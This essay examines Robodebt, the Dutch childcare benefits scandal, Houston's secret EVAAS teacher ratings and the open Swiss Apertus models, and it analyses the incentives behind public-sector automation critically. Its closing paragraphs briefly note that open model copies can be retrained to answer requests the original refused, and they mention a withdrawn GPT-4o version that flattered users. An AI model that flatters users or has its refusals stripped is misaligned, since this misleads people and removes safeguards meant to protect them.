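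## Public-service deployment: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Like NEDA's callers, people who claim government benefits cannot switch to another provider. A government agency can have strong financial reasons to cut corners even though it has no owners to enrich. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials had promised savings they could achieve only by claiming debts unlawfully. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority under pressure to stop fraud ruined thousands of families, and its risk model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor.

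### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that people had declared while on benefits. When the two did not match, the department sent the person a letter telling them to explain the difference online, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the official inquiry's report. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year. In any fortnight where this averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the department claimed an overpayment and could add a 10% penalty.

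Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit for the other half. The example below uses hypothetical figures but follows the same pattern. The student can earn $400 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. Sums in this and the following Australian examples are in Australian dollars.

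| Each fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $450 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $300 |

The student declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The system would still claim $3,900 (13 × $300), and the penalty would bring the debt to $4,290.

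Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who earns $200 and $600 in alternate fortnights should lose $100 of benefit in each $600 fortnight, but their average is $400, so the system would detect no overpayment. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which few people on benefits have. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, found that among recipients with earnings, at most 10% on any of the main payments had a stable income over the year, and under 3% on youth payments did.

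The department had reason to know this. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts produced by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### The savings in the budget

Before Robodebt, compliance officers used the same data only as a reason to look more closely. Each year they reviewed the roughly 20,000 files most likely to contain an overpayment, and asked employers for details if necessary. The government expected a package of measures in its 2015 budget to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new method. The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years and expected them to save $1.1 billion gross, or about $1,270 per review.

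This estimate assumed that a mismatch in the records usually meant a debt. It also did not account for earlier reviews, which had probably already found most of the money. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Because the department averaged the income of people who did not respond, this should have warned officials that most debts would rest on guesswork. The department expanded the scheme anyway, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week.

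The online system then worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. According to the inquiry's final estimate, given in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Robodebt cost $971 million to run and wind up and saved $406 million, leaving the government with a loss of $565 million before any later compensation.

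### The legal advice that officials set aside

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Lawyers repeatedly told the government that income averaging alone could not prove a debt.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, doubt that averaging fits the law | Human Services removed any mention of averaging from the proposal, and Cabinet read that nothing would change in how income was assessed |
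| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice | The department's permanent head told staff to stop preparing it |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal members overturn debts based on averaging | Human Services corrected those cases and continued with the others |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
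| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors find no legal basis for averaging | Human Services sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agrees with them | The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November |

The first row mattered most, because a change in the law would have gone to Parliament. It would have changed the terms of people's benefits years after they received them, and would surely have met opposition. By leaving averaging out of the proposal, officials avoided that debate and kept the savings.

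### The sums, the findings and the settlements

The government wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). In 2023 the prime minister gave a higher figure of 526,000 people. The government took the money from people's benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands, and the inquiry learned of another death that appeared to result from one of the letters.

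A Royal Commission, an official inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. She also found that it was clear by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that ministers and officials had responded by attacking its critics in the media.

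The commissioner referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while Human Services was preparing the plan for Cabinet, and Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that Morrison was among the six and that the investigators made no finding of corruption against him.

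The government cancelled or refunded the debts and in 2021 paid a further $112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly act beyond their powers and harm someone. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People who had paid a false debt can take $1,750 without proving loss or apply for more, up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. No court ruled on the misfeasance claim, although Beach thought it was strong for the years after 2017.

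The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never owed.

### Why simple automation bears on AI

Robodebt divided one number by another and applied fixed rules, without using machine learning. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said it was "not technically an AI system". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) classifies it as automated decision-making, a wider category that includes many AI systems.

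An agency could repeat the scheme's worst faults with a much better model. Officials treated an estimate as proof and made people disprove it, and they used automation to claim debts faster than anyone could check them. If a machine-learning system were right about 95% of the overpayments it flagged, and it sent 20,000 letters a week, 1,000 people would still get a false demand every week. Many of them would no longer have the payslips to disprove it.

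Machine learning would also make errors harder to expose. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, but once critics worked out that it was averaging income, anyone could show with simple arithmetic why this was wrong. A person who receives a score based on hundreds of learned weights cannot check it this way.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of formal childcare. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, awarded the benefit, recovered overpayments and checked whether parents were following the rules. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

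From 2013, Toeslagen used a machine-learning model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. Its inputs included the household's income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Staff then manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that staff were not told why an application had scored highly, and that a low income could raise the score.

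A model trained on past checks can make an old suspicion look like evidence. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. Staff who distrust foreigners check 100 Dutch applications and 500 non-Dutch ones, so they find 10 mistakes by Dutch parents and 50 by non-Dutch parents. A model that treats every unchecked application as correct would calculate that non-Dutch parents are five times as likely to make mistakes. Leaving out nationality would not fully solve this, because income or address could partly indicate it.

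The regulator's inquiry began with complaints from two childcare businesses. Nextens reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, lost the benefit.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), the regulator's report, held that Toeslagen had processed nationality unlawfully in three ways: it kept data on dual nationality that it did not need, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. Computable reports that Toeslagen should have erased the dual nationality data in January 2014. The regulator fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister in charge of benefits, told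 parliament that she had accepted the regulator's conclusions.

### What happened to the families

The risk model only selected people for a check. The harm came largely from the very strict reading of the law that officials then applied. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents had to pay €2,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,500, Toeslagen could demand the whole €10,000 back. Parents it accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a normal repayment plan, so a missing receipt could leave a family with a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

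Families lost homes, jobs and marriages. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. More than 1,600 of their children were placed in care at some point. This figure caused particular anger, although the Dutch statistics office later found no sign that placements were more common than among similar families.

The risk model played no part in many victims' cases, because Toeslagen's fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their customers. Removing the model would therefore not have prevented the scandal. But the model influenced who faced the strict rules, and made foreigners and people on low incomes more likely to do so.

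A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend Onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, notes that an earlier advisory committee had written of "institutionele vooringenomenheid" (institutional bias).

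### Savings targets in place of profit

Neither agency could pay out a surplus, but both had a financial target. Robodebt's target was in the national budget. Dutch politicians wanted quick results after criminals based in Bulgaria defrauded the benefits system, and Amnesty found that anti-fraud work had to bring in enough money to cover its own costs. An official with such a target has a reason to recover money from careless or confused parents as well as from fraudsters.

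In Hart's contracting model, a public employee needs permission to cut costs and so has little reason to try. The model does not predict Robodebt because it assumes that the government cares about lost quality. Australian ministers wanted the savings and showed little interest in how the scheme treated people, so officials had both permission and encouragement to cut costs. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commissioner found that concerns about the plan went unspoken or unheard because staff felt they had to "just get it done".

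Automation makes this pressure more dangerous by making each claim cheap. If a review takes $400 of staff time, an agency on a savings target has to expect at least $400 back, so it chooses strong cases. If an automatic letter costs $10, the agency can gain by writing to someone with a 1% chance of owing $2,000. For every hundred such letters, 99 people who owe nothing may each spend a day looking for old payslips, but the agency's accounts don't include that time. A company that sends bills has the same temptation, but its customers can usually leave if they receive a false bill, and it generally has to go to court to force payment.

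The Australian government could deduct the money it claimed from a person's next benefit payment. Unlike a company, it could also change the law in its own favour. In 2016, while Robodebt was running, Parliament removed a six-year limit on recovering social security debts and let the department stop some debtors from leaving the country.

### The remedies compared

The state also employs or appoints many of the people who are supposed to supervise it. This worked poorly in both countries for years.

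| Remedy | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Investigated in 2017, but officials misled him, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound | Recommended in 2017 that the state compensate 232 parents, which it did not do at the time |
| Tribunals and courts | Tribunal members overturned individual debts, and two court cases forced the government to stop in 2019 | The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 |
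| Public inquiry | Royal Commission, 2022 to 2023 | Parliamentary committee, 2020 |
| Access to documents | Cabinet secrecy covered key papers | Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out |

The Australian tribunal helped people who appealed, but it did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with false debts could not learn from them. Human Services could keep losing cases without changing its method. When Amato and Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court, the department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. A company can similarly try to avoid a ruling on its practices by settling with customers one at a time.

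Public inquiries established what happened better than anything available against a company, but they are a poor way to stop harm in time. Character.AI and Google settled the cases over teenagers' deaths before trial, and much of the internal evidence never became public. The Robodebt Royal Commission published evidence showing who had received which advice and when, and its documents led directly to the second settlement, which was more than four times the size of the first. But the commission came about three years after the scheme had ended, and only after a change of government.

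The Dutch fine came out of public money, and parents received none of it. The government's resignation was a heavier penalty, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government.

Freedom of information laws give anyone a right to request records from the government, but not from a private company. Exemptions can still cover the records that matter most. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed repealing the exemption for Cabinet documents and keeping them confidential only where there was an identifiable public interest reason. The government did not agree. The commissioner also wanted agencies to tell people when they use automated decisions, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give a clear route to a review, with a separate body to monitor and audit such systems.

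The government accepted both the legal framework for automation and the monitoring body (UTS, 2023). The Anti-Corruption Commission found that the government had since reformed the budget process and agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. The reforms to automation were slower. An opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) said that nothing had changed, and described newer assessment systems in which even a successful review only leads to another assessment by the system. The legal scholar Terry Carney, who had ruled against averaged debts as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. This seems right, since another government could set another savings target. In the European Union, the AI Act would at least require a benefits office to assess the effects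 on people's rights before using such a system.

### Private vendors and trade secrets

Governments often buy these systems instead of building them. A vendor can bring skills that an agency lacks, and can sometimes raise criticisms that staff cannot. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with Robodebt's practical problems. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took receipt of it, and a consultant has little reason to press a report on a client that does not want it.

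A vendor may also keep its method secret from the people it affects. Trade secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it, and freedom of information laws often exempt such information from disclosure. The public school district in Houston, Texas, used a system called EVAAS to rate its teachers. The software company SAS compared students' test results with the results its model predicted and attributed part of the difference to the teacher. The district wanted to dismiss teachers with persistently low ratings. Teachers could not check their ratings because SAS treated its software and calculations as trade secrets, and the district did not have them either.

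The district also had a financial reason not to correct mistakes. It told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's rating. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, the right to a fair procedure, to go to trial. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and wrote that the remedy would be to stop the district from making such serious decisions with a method nobody could verify. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not test.

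This is a sensible division of responsibility. A vendor has a legitimate interest in protecting its product, but a public body can choose not to buy one it cannot explain. The public body's power to insist on access is greatest before it signs the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. Afterwards, switching may be expensive, and the officials who chose the product may not want to find fault with it.

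Owning the system does not guarantee openness either. Human Services wrote Robodebt's rules itself and had no vendor's secrets to protect, but the people it pursued for debts could not find out how it had calculated them.

### Apertus and the case for public AI

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre took openness much further. In September 2025 they released Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download and use the models, including for profit. Many companies publish their models' parameters, but the Apertus team also published the training code, the methods for assembling the data, and intermediate versions of the models.

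The economic case for public funding is the same as for safety research, since people benefit without paying. A company that published everything would help its rivals and might give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. A taxpayer-funded university loses much less by publishing, and other researchers' use of its work counts as a success.

Public funding particularly affected the data. The team trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens covering more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% in languages other than English. Romansh and Swiss German have too few speakers to attract much commercial investment, but a Swiss public body has good reason to include them. The team also left out websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if it had copies from before the request. It excluded a small share of tokens from the training target to make the models less likely to memorise whole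 passages. A company could do all of this, but it would be giving up data that its competitors might use.

Openness also helps with safety testing. Outsiders who suspect that Apertus treats one nationality unfairly can test it as often as they like, search the training data for the cause and compare earlier versions to see when the problem appeared. With a closed commercial model, they can usually study only its answers. The Apertus team published its own results on tests of bias, toxic language and harmful requests, and others can repeat the tests without asking permission. But openness doesn't fund testing, and a public project still has to pay people to look for dangers.

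Apertus could not match the leading companies in scale. Training took about 6 million GPU hours, which would cost $12 million at a hypothetical $2 an hour. A public programme a thousand times as large would cost $12 billion, or 1.5% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing. On general knowledge tests, the larger Apertus model scored about the same as a model of similar size that Meta had released a year earlier. By December 2026 the original Apertus models were 15 months old and far behind the best commercial ones. They remain useful for research, translation and work on documents that an organisation wants to keep on its own computers, but a school or clinic that needs the most capable assistant would still have to buy it from a company.

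Using a publicly developed model does not change a public deployer's incentives either. If a benefits office used Apertus to decide whom to pursue for debts, claimants' lawyers could examine the model, which would be a real improvement on Houston. But they would also need the office's instructions to the model, its rules for acting on the answers and its savings target, and the model download includes none of these.

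Publishing a model also limits its developer's ability to withdraw it. The Australian government could end Robodebt in a day once it decided to, and OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. The Swiss universities can release a safer version of Apertus, but they cannot recall existing copies, and anyone with modest resources can retrain a copy to answer requests the original would refuse. That risk is tolerable for a model well behind the leading ones, but it would be much harder to accept if public funding closed the gap.
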